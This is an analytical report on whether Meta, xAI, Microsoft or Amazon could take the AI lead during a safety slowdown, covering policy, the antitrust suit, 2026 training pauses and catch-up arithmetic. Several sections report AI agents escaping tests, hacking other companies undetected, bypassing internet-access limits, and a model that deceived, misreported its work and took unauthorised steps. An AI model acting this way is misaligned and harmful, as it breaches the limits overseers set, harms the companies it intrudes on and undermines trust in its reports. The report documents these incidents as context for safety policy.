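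On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft and Amazon were not among the signatories, though both had developed or were developing large models of their own. The accord's checks on how companies manage risk could expose a reason to stop, but they don't require anyone to train more slowly.

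On 14 September, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) opened a public consultation on a code of conduct for Microsoft's MAI models. Nadella presented the code as the basis for those models, alongside customers' control over their own data and models. He didn't present it as a limit on the pace of training, and Microsoft was pre-training MAI-Base-2 that month.

| Company | Position on slowing together | Signed the accord | Written condition for stopping |
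|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Rejects it | Yes | Stop development at a critical risk it can't reduce |
| xAI | Musk endorsed it, then promised to accelerate | Yes | Conditions mainly on release |
| Microsoft | Welcomes "deliberate pacing" | No | Pause development if it can't sufficiently reduce a risk |
| Amazon | Has not taken one | No | Safeguards before deployment |

Of the four companies, Meta has the strongest recent models and is the most clearly opposed to a joint pause. Persuading Meta to join would therefore reduce the chance of one of the four taking the lead more than persuading Microsoft and Amazon would.

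### Incidents, lawsuits and customers

Security incidents might force a follower to slow down. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped tests and hacked other companies, and some of the intrusions went unnoticed for months. A Meta model also reportedly entered another company's systems during a test in 2026, so the problem isn't limited to the leading labs. Followers will probably have more such incidents as their agents improve.

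An incident would interrupt reinforcement learning and testing more than pre-training, because the danger arises when a model runs programs and may have access to the internet. During pre-training, a model only predicts text and has no tools to reach another computer. A company could therefore limit the delay by suspending reinforcement learning and testing while it continued pre-training its next base model. Meta released a new language model or a new version of one every month from July to November, so an incident evidently didn't stop its work for long. A halt of a few weeks might not show in that schedule, however.

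Liability has been slow to change what large companies do. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of state attorneys general that it misled people about the harm its social media platforms might do to children and teenagers. The settlement was only about an eighth of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026, and it came many years after the products launched. An AI company could likewise take the lead long before a court decided what harm its models had done to other people.

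Customers can react faster. Microsoft and Amazon sell mainly to businesses, which could move their work elsewhere after a serious breach. Amazon could lose far more in its cloud business than it currently earns from its own models. But a business that distrusts Amazon's model can stay on Amazon's cloud and use Claude instead. Losing customers' trust would give Amazon much more reason to hold back an agent or restrict its permissions than to stop training the next model.

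### European and state law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of such models have to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue. MAI-Base-2 is above the threshold by the earlier estimates, Grok 4 is far above it, and Ergo is close to it.

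Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the part on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe" (quoted in AI Magazine, 2025). The Act governs models that companies offer in Europe, so a company could train a model in the United States and release it in that country first.

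California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, has a higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. Grok 4 is above California's threshold. The pre-training of MAI-Base-2 and Ergo probably isn't, though later training also counts toward the total. So companies face stricter rules as they approach the frontier. These rules add paperwork and make accidents harder to hide, but neither state limits how fast companies can develop AI.

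### Washington and the investors

The federal government has mostly opposed a slowdown. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Without his support, Congress is unlikely to pass a law that makes Meta stop. Chinese reactions have not helped those who want a global deal. China Daily, a state newspaper, objected that a safety framework without China "is not quite global", which gives American companies another reason to say their restraint would achieve nothing.

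Voters may be less friendly to the industry than the president is. Hindustan Times reports that in November's elections they rejected the rapid building of data centres and opposed politicians who promised faster deployment of AI. If local governments respond by refusing permits, they could slow xAI and Meta, which both depend on very large new sites. Refusals would take a year or more to have much effect, because the companies already have hundreds of thousands of chips running.

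Investors want a return on those chips, whether or not it comes from a frontier model. Jassy said Amazon had sold all its computing capacity for 2026 and nearly all of it for 2027, and that customers had already reserved much of 2028. He also said the cost of running models must fall by about a factor of ten before most large companies use AI deeply in their main systems. Amazon's shareholders could reasonably prefer that it rent out chips and make models cheaper to run. SpaceX's shareholders could make the same case, since the company already gets more than half its revenue from renting out compute. But Zuckerberg and Musk hold voting control of their companies, so other shareholders can't easily force either of them to stop or continue training.

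### The antitrust suit

An agreement between AI companies to slow down could violate American competition law. The Sherman Act prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a successful plaintiff can recover three times its damages. A company can generally slow its own work legally if it makes no agreement with its rivals.

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the suit in federal court in Northern California over the alleged slowdown agreement. They want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that Amodei's essay and the public replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis on 12 September amounted to much of the agreement. They say it began in July, when the leading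 labs signed a statement admitting to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

The plaintiffs accept that development should slow for safety. They object that Amodei's plan "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability", which is close to Zuckerberg's argument. Even if they won, a lab could still pause on its own or obey a law requiring a slowdown.

SpaceX tried to get its part of the case separated and sent to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to separate the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision was procedural, and there is no sign yet of a ruling on whether the companies agreed to anything unlawful.

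xAI is the only one of the four followers among the defendants. It could point to Musk's promise to accelerate as evidence that it never joined a slowdown, so the suit gives it one more reason not to start. Microsoft escaped being sued although Nadella had also welcomed slower pacing, perhaps because he replied a day later and in vaguer terms. Its lawyers would now have good reason to advise him against promising anything more specific alongside competitors. Meta and Amazon have the least exposure, because neither agreed to slow down with anyone.

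The government could remove this obstacle. Amodei asked it to mediate talks between the labs, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work on safety. That is true of measures a lab can take alone, but a pause that included Meta and Microsoft would require competitors to agree, and without a waiver each would risk being sued for joining.

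## What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training twice between July and November 2026 without waiting for an agreement, mostly after their models had reached computers they were supposed to stay out of. These pauses are the closest thing so far to a test of whether Meta, xAI, Microsoft or Amazon could take the lead, but the test is very weak because they lasted days or weeks and much of the labs' work continued. Google doesn't appear to have announced anything similar.

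### What stopped and what carried on

| Lab and period | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs, other research, products | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, until late August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Lower-risk training, products | Several weeks, longer for some environments |
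| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and internal use with tools, for its most capable models | Products | 11 days at most, until 1 October |
| Anthropic, from November | Pre-training of its next model | Smaller-scale research, products | At least six weeks, until January |

OpenAI's first halt followed an incident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then let each kind of work resume once that work was secure enough. The two-week halt to reinforcement learning was an additional measure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the largest run restarted on 28 August and that some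 smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and product work continued.

Anthropic's first halt became public only when it was mostly over. In mid-August the company said its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by then. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic had stopped using certain environments rather than stopped training a whole model.

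OpenAI's September halt was wider but short. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access, and OpenAI permanently stopped that run. By 25 September, it had also paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. If "with tool-use" applies to training as well as inference, pre-training may have continued, because models don't use tools during pre-training.

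OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce it until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it restarted "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference". OpenAI didn't mention pre-training, which fits the narrower reading of the pause. The 11 days in the headline count from 20 September, when OpenAI stopped a single run. The wider pause began later and may have lasted only six days.

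Anthropic's second halt is the only one that clearly covers the pre-training of a frontier model, and it was still in force in early December. In a 30 November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed this work from November to January because it wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, not because of an incident (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects smaller experiments to make up for part of the delay and will wait longer if security isn't good enough by January.

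### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and took unauthorised steps. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying it "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Astra was not the model involved in the incident of 20 September.

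OpenAI stopped only the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It planned to keep the base model and train it further with reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI soon released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost.

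### What the companies released during these months

| 2026 | Leading labs | The four companies |
|---|---|---|
| July | | Muse Spark 1.1, Grok 4.5 |
| August | Claude Opus 5 (available by mid-month) | Muse Spark 1.2, Grok 4.6; Microsoft starts pre-training MAI-Base-2 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (3rd), Claude Opus 5.5 (22nd), Claude Sonnet 5.5 (28th), GPT-6.1 Sol (29th) | Muse Spark 1.3 (2nd), Grok 4.7; Microsoft finishes pre-training MAI-Base-2 |
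| October | Gemini 4 Argon (available by the 12th) | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full (12th) |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 (9th), GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Muse Ember (9th), MAI Code 2 and other Microsoft models (17th); Grok 4.8 in reinforcement learning |
| 1 December | | Ergo |

None of the four companies visibly slowed down, but the leading labs also kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI stopped its September run, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. While OpenAI was held up, Anthropic took the lead on the Artificial Analysis index, not Meta or xAI.

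OpenAI also recovered quickly. By late November its models were back among those tied at 62 on the index. It evidently didn't lose its place among the leaders by halting for a week or two, although it might have been further ahead if it hadn't.

### The gap before and after

Artificial Analysis changed its index too often for one version to cover July to November, so the table gives the gap in points between the leading labs' best public model and the four companies' best under each version.

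| Date | August version | Version 4.3 and its minor updates | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-July | 6 | | |
| Mid-August | 2 | | |
| Early September | | 5 | 20 |
| Late September | | 10 | 21 |
| Mid-October | | 2 | 8 to 14 |
| Late November | | | 12 to 18 |

The ranges for version 5 are based on an assumed score for Muse Wonder Full of between 44 (the standard Muse Wonder's score) and 50 (the highest possible given its rank).

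Version 5 is the best choice for the September pause because it covers the longest period. On that version, the gap was about 20 points before the pause and 8 to 14 points after it. Meta's Muse Wonder Full came out three weeks after OpenAI stopped its run and 11 days after it resumed. Meta couldn't have pre-trained a larger base model, post-trained it and tested it in three weeks, so it must have begun that work much earlier rather than using the pause to catch up.

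The gap then grew by 4 points between mid-October and late November, after OpenAI had resumed training. The leading labs' top score rose from 58 to 62, while Meta released nothing stronger than Muse Wonder Full. This doesn't show that ending the pause hurt Meta, because both changes in the gap are the usual jumps that follow a new release.

The August version shows the gap narrowing similarly around OpenAI's first halt. xAI's Grok 4.6 cut it from 6 points to 2, but the model came out within weeks of the Hugging Face incident, and xAI had been developing it alongside Cursor before then.

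### How large an effect the index could detect

Such short pauses would have had a tiny effect. During parts of 2026, the top score on the index rose by 2 to 3 points a month. If every leading lab had stopped completely for 11 days, the top score would have ended up about 1 point lower. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises about 15 points a year, the difference would have been less than half a point. Only OpenAI stopped, and only partly, so the real effect must have been smaller.

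The gap normally moves by much more than that. On version 4.3 it was 5, 10 and 2 points on three dates within six weeks, which gives a standard deviation of about 4. If one reading before a pause and one after it both vary by this much, the change between them would need to be about

2 × √2 × 4 ≈ 11 points

to stand out at the usual statistical standard. Three readings are too few to measure the variation well, and the formula treats the two readings as independent, so this threshold is rough. But it is around ten times the largest effect that the September pause could have had. Followers improving at the leaders' usual 2 to 3 points a month would need roughly four to six months to gain 11 points on a frontier that had stopped.

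### Other reasons the comparison is weak

Most effects of the pauses were hard to see because the labs had finished or nearly finished models to release. OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August and began rolling out GPT-6 Astra six days later, on 3 September. It had trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips in its largest training run up to then, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The paused reinforcement learning run was for later versions of Astra, so any delay would have affected models released after September.

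The followers' models also take time to develop. Microsoft finished pre-training MAI-Base-2 in September and was still working on the model's reasoning in late November. If Microsoft had responded to OpenAI's first halt by starting a larger run, customers might not have seen the resulting model by December.

The followers also had little chance to respond. OpenAI announced its two-week halt on 18 August, when it was already over, and Anthropic disclosed its own halt two weeks after that. Meta and xAI learned of OpenAI's September pause while it was going on, but it ended within a week. A company that knew its competitors would stop for a year might hire their researchers or give its own laboratory more chips, but it would not do so for a six-day pause.

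The months before July were not a normal baseline either. In April Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, after finding more flaws than its reviewers could handle. It moved about 150 product engineers to security and similar work, and some researchers temporarily left pre-training or reinforcement learning to help. If this slowed Anthropic's model development, some of the delay would have shown up in the summer, before or during the pauses.

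Some of the new safeguards may also delay training more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed for the model activity it watches. If it added that much to an entire 60-day run, the run would take 72 days on the same chips. The 12-day delay would be longer than the September pause, and it would recur on every such run unless OpenAI added chips or reduced the compute used for monitoring.

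Anthropic has accepted a smaller recurring delay. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next ones, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). UNN also reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If that is right, 14 days without AI help would set Anthropic back about a week. The actual delay should be shorter, because its researchers can keep using the previous model.

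Finally, with only four followers, a single mistake can change the result. The error that apparently spoiled Grok 4.7 had nothing to do with OpenAI's pause, but it left xAI 12 points behind in the same month. If the training had gone well, xAI might have appeared to benefit from a pause that made no difference to it.

### What length and scope would be informative

Anthropic's current delay is a better test than the earlier halts because it affects the base model that later work depends on. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the recent pace, six weeks equals 3 to 4 points on the index, or a sixth to a third of the four companies' deficit in late November. That could matter commercially, but it is far too small for a before-and-after comparison to detect. The effect also won't be visible until Anthropic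 releases the delayed model, probably in spring 2027 at the earliest if post-training takes as long as it has at Microsoft and xAI.

A pause would probably have to last six to nine months to show clearly whether the followers could catch up. The leading labs would need two or three months to release the models they had nearly finished, and the followers would then need another four to six months to gain 11 points. All three leading labs would have to stop both pre-training and large reinforcement learning runs, because any lab still training would keep advancing the frontier, as Anthropic did in September.

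The labs would also have to announce the start and planned end of the pause in advance, and let outsiders confirm that they had stopped. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a non-profit on AI standards, asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). He wanted this for safety, but it would also make the followers' response much easier to measure. Artificial Analysis or someone else would need to keep the same version of an index running throughout the pause.

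Even a pause on those terms would mostly show how fast the followers catch up. If they gained 2 to 3 points a month, they would close a gap of 12 to 18 points four to nine months after the leading labs ran out of finished models. Observers could begin to see whether Meta or another follower could improve on the best existing model only after that, so a useful test would probably take more than a year.

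## Why catching up differs from leading

A company that is catching up knows its goal is achievable because another company has already achieved it. It can also hire some of that company's staff, buy its products and copy what it publishes. Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon would have all of this help at the start of a slowdown, but most of it would run out at about the time one of them caught up with the top labs. From then on, that company's speed would depend mainly on its own discoveries.

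### How the four companies compare

Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Google and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. But the compute their AI laboratories use is a better guide to what they could train than the compute they own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 Meta's laboratory used the equivalent of about 1.0 million H100 chips and xAI about 0.6 million. The estimates for the leading labs were 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind and 1.7 million for OpenAI. Meta's figure could be from 0.6 to 1.6 million, and there is no comparable estimate for Microsoft's or Amazon's own model teams.

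| | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for its own models | About 1.0 million H100 equivalents in December 2025, growing fast | About 0.6 million then; many more chips since, but it rents out a large share | 16,000 newer chips for its largest known run | Unpublished; most chips go to customers |
| Researchers | Many from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Most founders gone; engineers from Cursor and Starlink | A growing team, including several people from Ai2 | A new group under Abbeel |
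| Lag of its best model | 1 to 5 months | 3 to 6 months | More than 4 months | 4 to 12 months |
| Rights to others' work | Nothing special | Cursor's coding data | OpenAI's models until 2032, its methods until 2030 at the latest | Nothing special known |
| Willingness to continue | Rejects a joint slowdown | Musk backs a slower pace but promises to accelerate | Welcomes "deliberate pacing" but keeps training | Takes no position; plans larger models |

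Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon could each pay for a frontier training run many times over, and all four are still training models. The leading labs do not appear to have had to copy any advance from them as important as reasoning models. The four differ more in what they lack. xAI has chips and data but has lost many of its senior researchers. Microsoft has a licence to build on OpenAI's work but has little experience with very large training runs. Amazon lacks both that experience and such a licence. Meta has the fewest obvious gaps.

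Meta's history also shows that having a lot of compute doesn't guarantee a leading model. At the end of 2025, its lab was using about 84% as much compute as Anthropic, by central estimates, but its best released model was still Llama 4 Maverick, with an ECI score of 132. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, scored 154, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

### What a follower gets from a moving frontier

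Knowing that an idea works may be the most valuable help a follower gets from the leader. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A follower that knows which experiment succeeded can skip many of the others. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, every competitor learned that this kind of training was worth investing in, even though OpenAI didn't publish the method. Amazon released its own reasoning models about 15 months later, and Meta took 19 months.

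Followers also learn from published methods, from researchers they hire and from open-weight models. They can distill stronger models, and their programmers can use Claude or GPT to write code. The times in the table are judgments about how long each source would keep helping them if the three leading labs stopped training.

| Source of help | What would change in a pause | When it would run out |
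|---|---|---|
| Proof that an idea works | The labs would release the models they had nearly finished, and then nothing new | New ideas after 2 or 3 months; copying the old ones could take another year |
| Published methods | The paused labs might publish less about training, but universities and Chinese developers would continue | Probably never completely |
| Hired researchers | Hiring would get easier, but new hires would bring no newer discoveries | Within about a year |
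| Distillation | The labs' models would stay on sale without improving | When the follower drew level |
| Open-weight models | Chinese developers would continue, with no American leader to copy | When the follower passed them, which Meta may already have done |
| Coding assistants | They would stay on sale without improving | When the follower's own model was better |

A pause might even help the followers more at first, because the models they study would stop changing every seven weeks. But distillation is becoming harder. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against it in Claude Fable 5.2. Microsoft would lose less than the others if distillation stopped working, because it already trains its models without copying other companies' answers.

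Leading labs also give followers a target. When competitors publish scores on a hard test, a follower knows which skill customers will compare and can build training tasks for it. Meta reported that Muse Wonder Full scored 79.0 on the software engineering test DeepSWE 1.1, against 74.2 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to ASCII.jp's *Meta、いきなりフロンティアAIモデル競争へ Opus 5.5やAstraを上回るベンチマークも*. Opus 5.5 still had the higher overall score on the Artificial Analysis index. Beating the leader on a known test is easier than working out which ability nobody has yet trained or measured.

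### Why cheaper catching up may not mean a faster frontier

Researchers usually measure improvements in method by how much less training compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. If they need a third as much, methods have become three times as efficient. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that efficiency doubled about every 8 months, or nearly tripled each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Amodei's 2025 guess of about a fourfold gain each year.

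More recent estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the ECI and uses it to estimate a sixfold gain a year. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, estimated a 16- to 60-fold gain a year in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*.

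| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | About 3 times | Doubling every 4.5 to 14.3 months |
| Models that set capability records | About 6 times | 1 to 50 times |
| The most efficient models of their time | About 9 times | 3 to 40 times |
| Catching up to a known level, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times | The author's overall guess is 20, with a range of 2 to 200 |

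The last estimate is so much higher partly because it measures how quickly the compute needed to repeat an existing result falls. For each score on the Artificial Analysis index, the MIRI researcher found the models that had reached it with the least training compute to date, and measured how quickly that minimum fell. The best developer's methods could improve much more slowly, because a developer repeating a result can train its model on an earlier model's answers and already knows the result is possible.

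A commenter objected that two very compute-hungry models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, accounted for most of the result. The author removed both and still got 16 to 44 times a year, and the commenter withdrew that objection. Other objections remain. Newer models may be better tuned to the benchmarks, and reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute each time they answer. But the commenter agreed with the author that threefold is too low for catching up, and both people expected the training compute needed for one particular score to fall about 13-fold over the next year.

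Better training data may explain much of the difference. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from data quality. One of the best sources of good data is a stronger model, which can write worked solutions and discard bad examples, and a follower can often use one. The company with the best model has to produce better data using only its current models and its staff.

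*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) gives the best evidence that the difference between catching up and leading may not matter much for the four companies. The paper compares 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and finds that training compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. A company's own methods mattered more for small, efficient models. If that still holds, Meta or xAI could advance the frontier mostly by training larger models.

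The result warrants some caution because Mertens and colleagues estimate compute with the 6ND rule, which leaves out most reinforcement learning, and their data stops in March 2025, when reasoning models were new. They could also include only released models, so a study like this would miss Meta's unreleased Behemoth, the clearest example of a large training run that failed for lack of know-how.

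By one estimate, Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's were only 2.3 times as efficient. But Microsoft's best-known models of that period were the small Phi models, which it trained partly on text from OpenAI's models. Some of that efficiency therefore probably came from learning from a stronger model rather than from Microsoft's own skill.

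Improvements in method also arrive unevenly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, an approach DeepMind published in 2022. If a few discoveries account for most of the progress, a follower working alone might find one in its first month or go years without one.

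The same paper found that these gains grow with scale. Ten years of better methods might cut the computing power needed for a tiny training run by a factor of only 20, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for the whole field. Small experiments can therefore miss important improvements, which gives companies that can afford large ones an advantage over universities and start-ups.

### The arithmetic of drawing level

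A follower 6 ECI points behind would have a substantial gap to close in practice. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time.

If the follower gains v points a year and the leaders gain u, the follower draws level after

12 × 6 / (v − u) months.

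| Follower's speed | Leaders stop completely | Leaders still gain 5 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | About 5 months | About 7 months |
| 7.5 points a year | About 10 months | About 29 months |

If a follower gains 15 points a year, roughly the leading labs' recent speed, it makes little difference whether those labs stop completely or only slow down. It matters a great deal to a follower moving at half that speed, and one gaining 5 points or fewer would never catch leaders who were still gaining 5. The right-hand column could represent either a slowdown or a pause in which the labs kept improving their existing models through small experiments and further post-training.

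These sums assume that the follower's speed stays the same, which is unlikely if part of it depends on having a leader to copy. A slightly better model splits the speed into the follower's own progress, a, and borrowed progress that shrinks with the gap, G:

speed = a + bG.

If the leaders stop when the follower is 6 points behind, the follower catches up after (1/b) × ln(1 + 6b/a) years. The table sets b so that the follower always starts at 15 points a year, and varies only how much of that speed comes from its own work.

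| Own speed, in points a year | Months to draw level | Points past the old frontier after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 24 |
| 7.5 | 7 | 11 |
| 5 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 11 | 2 |

Without any pause, the leaders would have gained 30 points in those 24 months. The follower catches up within a year in every row, but by the end of the pause it may have advanced the frontier by 24 points or by 2. Even if Meta matched the paused labs within eight months, observers would still know little about how fast it would progress after that.

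Ho and colleagues' results allow a rough guess at a follower's own rate of progress. Their estimate, converted to ECI points, is that the frontier rose about 13 points a year, and that about 7 of those would have come from better methods even if training compute had stayed fixed. The other 6 points correspond to using about 4.4 times as much training compute each year, so each doubling of training compute is worth about 3 points.

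A follower that doubled its training compute every year and found no new methods would therefore gain about 3 points a year. If it increased its compute as fast as the leaders had and benefited from half the usual progress in methods, it would gain nearly 10. Some of that progress would come from Chinese developers and universities. These figures suggest that a follower on its own might move at between a fifth and three quarters of the leaders' former speed. The true range is probably wider, because the estimated value of extra compute is based on three generations of Llama models, which Meta trained without much reinforcement learning.

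The followers' progress with leaders ahead of them is probably close to the most they could achieve alone. Meta's 22-point gain on the ECI in the year to April 2026 is a poor guide to its pace near the front, because it was starting from Llama 4. Once Meta was closer to the front, Artificial Analysis reported that Muse Spark gained 8 points on its index in three months, or just under 3 a month, while the leaders were gaining 2 to 3 a month.

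The heads of xAI and Meta both expect faster progress. Musk said in July that xAI's "rate of improvement is accelerating", according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Records 3-Day Slide*, but Grok 4.7 was disappointing when it followed two months later. Infobae's *Meta desafía a Anthropic y OpenAI con Muse Wonder* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg said in October that Meta's progress would probably feel considerably faster from then on. Meta had not released a stronger model by the end of November, but seven weeks is too short to judge his prediction.

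### Followers that became leaders

Anthropic is the most encouraging precedent. In July 2023, two years after its founding, its Claude 2 was about 5 points behind GPT-4 by Ho and colleagues' estimates. GPT-4 held the top score for about a year, so Anthropic was chasing a public frontier that had almost stopped, as a follower would during a pause. Claude 3 Opus narrowly passed GPT-4 in early 2024, a gain of roughly 10 points a year. Anthropic then continued at about the same speed, adding another 3 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet by June.

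Anthropic therefore didn't slow down when it reached the front. But its founders already had much of the research expertise that other companies have to build or buy. Several had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan had led OpenAI's early research on how performance improves with scale. Anthropic also had strong competitors to learn from throughout. OpenAI released GPT-4o, which was nearly as capable, between the two Claude models.

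Google took longer. It was behind when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the following month it merged its two main AI laboratories into Google DeepMind. According to Epoch AI, its Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 135 on the ECI in December 2024, below the 137 of OpenAI's older o1-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro set a record of 145 the following March, but the jump overstates Google's progress because Flash was a smaller and cheaper kind of model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 9 points higher eight months later, which was nearly the pace of the whole frontier.

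Google could take two years to catch up because its search business funded the work. It also had its own TPU chips and had made some of the field's most important discoveries, though it had been slow to turn its research into a product. Even with these advantages, it needed OpenAI to show that reasoning models worked, and by late 2026 it had again fallen well behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

Meta is similar to Google in money and chips, and it has hired people with experience like that of Anthropic's founders. But those founders had already worked together and owned a large part of their company. Meta's hires came from several labs, and another company can hire them away. Meta's research lab, FAIR, also has a thinner record in language models than Google.

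xAI has already led once, briefly, with Grok 4. That is better direct evidence than anything Meta, Microsoft or Amazon can offer. But it took xAI a year to get close to the top again, so it evidently had enough compute to reach the front and not enough research depth to stay there.

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's methods might substitute for some of the knowledge Anthropic's founders brought with them, if Microsoft's staff can use those methods well. Reading how another company solved a problem is less useful than having solved it, but much better than starting with nothing. Amazon designs its own chips, as Google does, but it would probably have to hire as Meta did before either precedent applied to it.

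Anthropic and Google each made their discoveries while at least two other strong labs were making and testing their own. If all three leading labs stopped, a follower that took the lead would have fewer ideas to borrow than any leader has had since GPT-4.

### Whether AI research assistants make the gap harder to close

The leading labs now use their own models for much of their research, so a small lead could grow as each better model speeds up work on the next. METR estimates that AI help roughly doubles Anthropic's rate of progress, though the estimate comes with many uncertainties, according to Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*. If Anthropic gains 15 points a year with this help, an equally skilled follower without it would gain 7.5 and fall further behind each month.

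The followers have AI help too, though, and much of it comes from the leaders. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable, the version anyone can buy, has stronger safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. A programmer at Meta or Amazon could in principle use nearly the same tool as one at Anthropic. Anthropic's staff get it earlier, but having older tools is a much smaller handicap than having no AI help. If a follower's tools are three months older, they score about 4 ECI points lower at the recent pace and can handle tasks roughly 60% as long.

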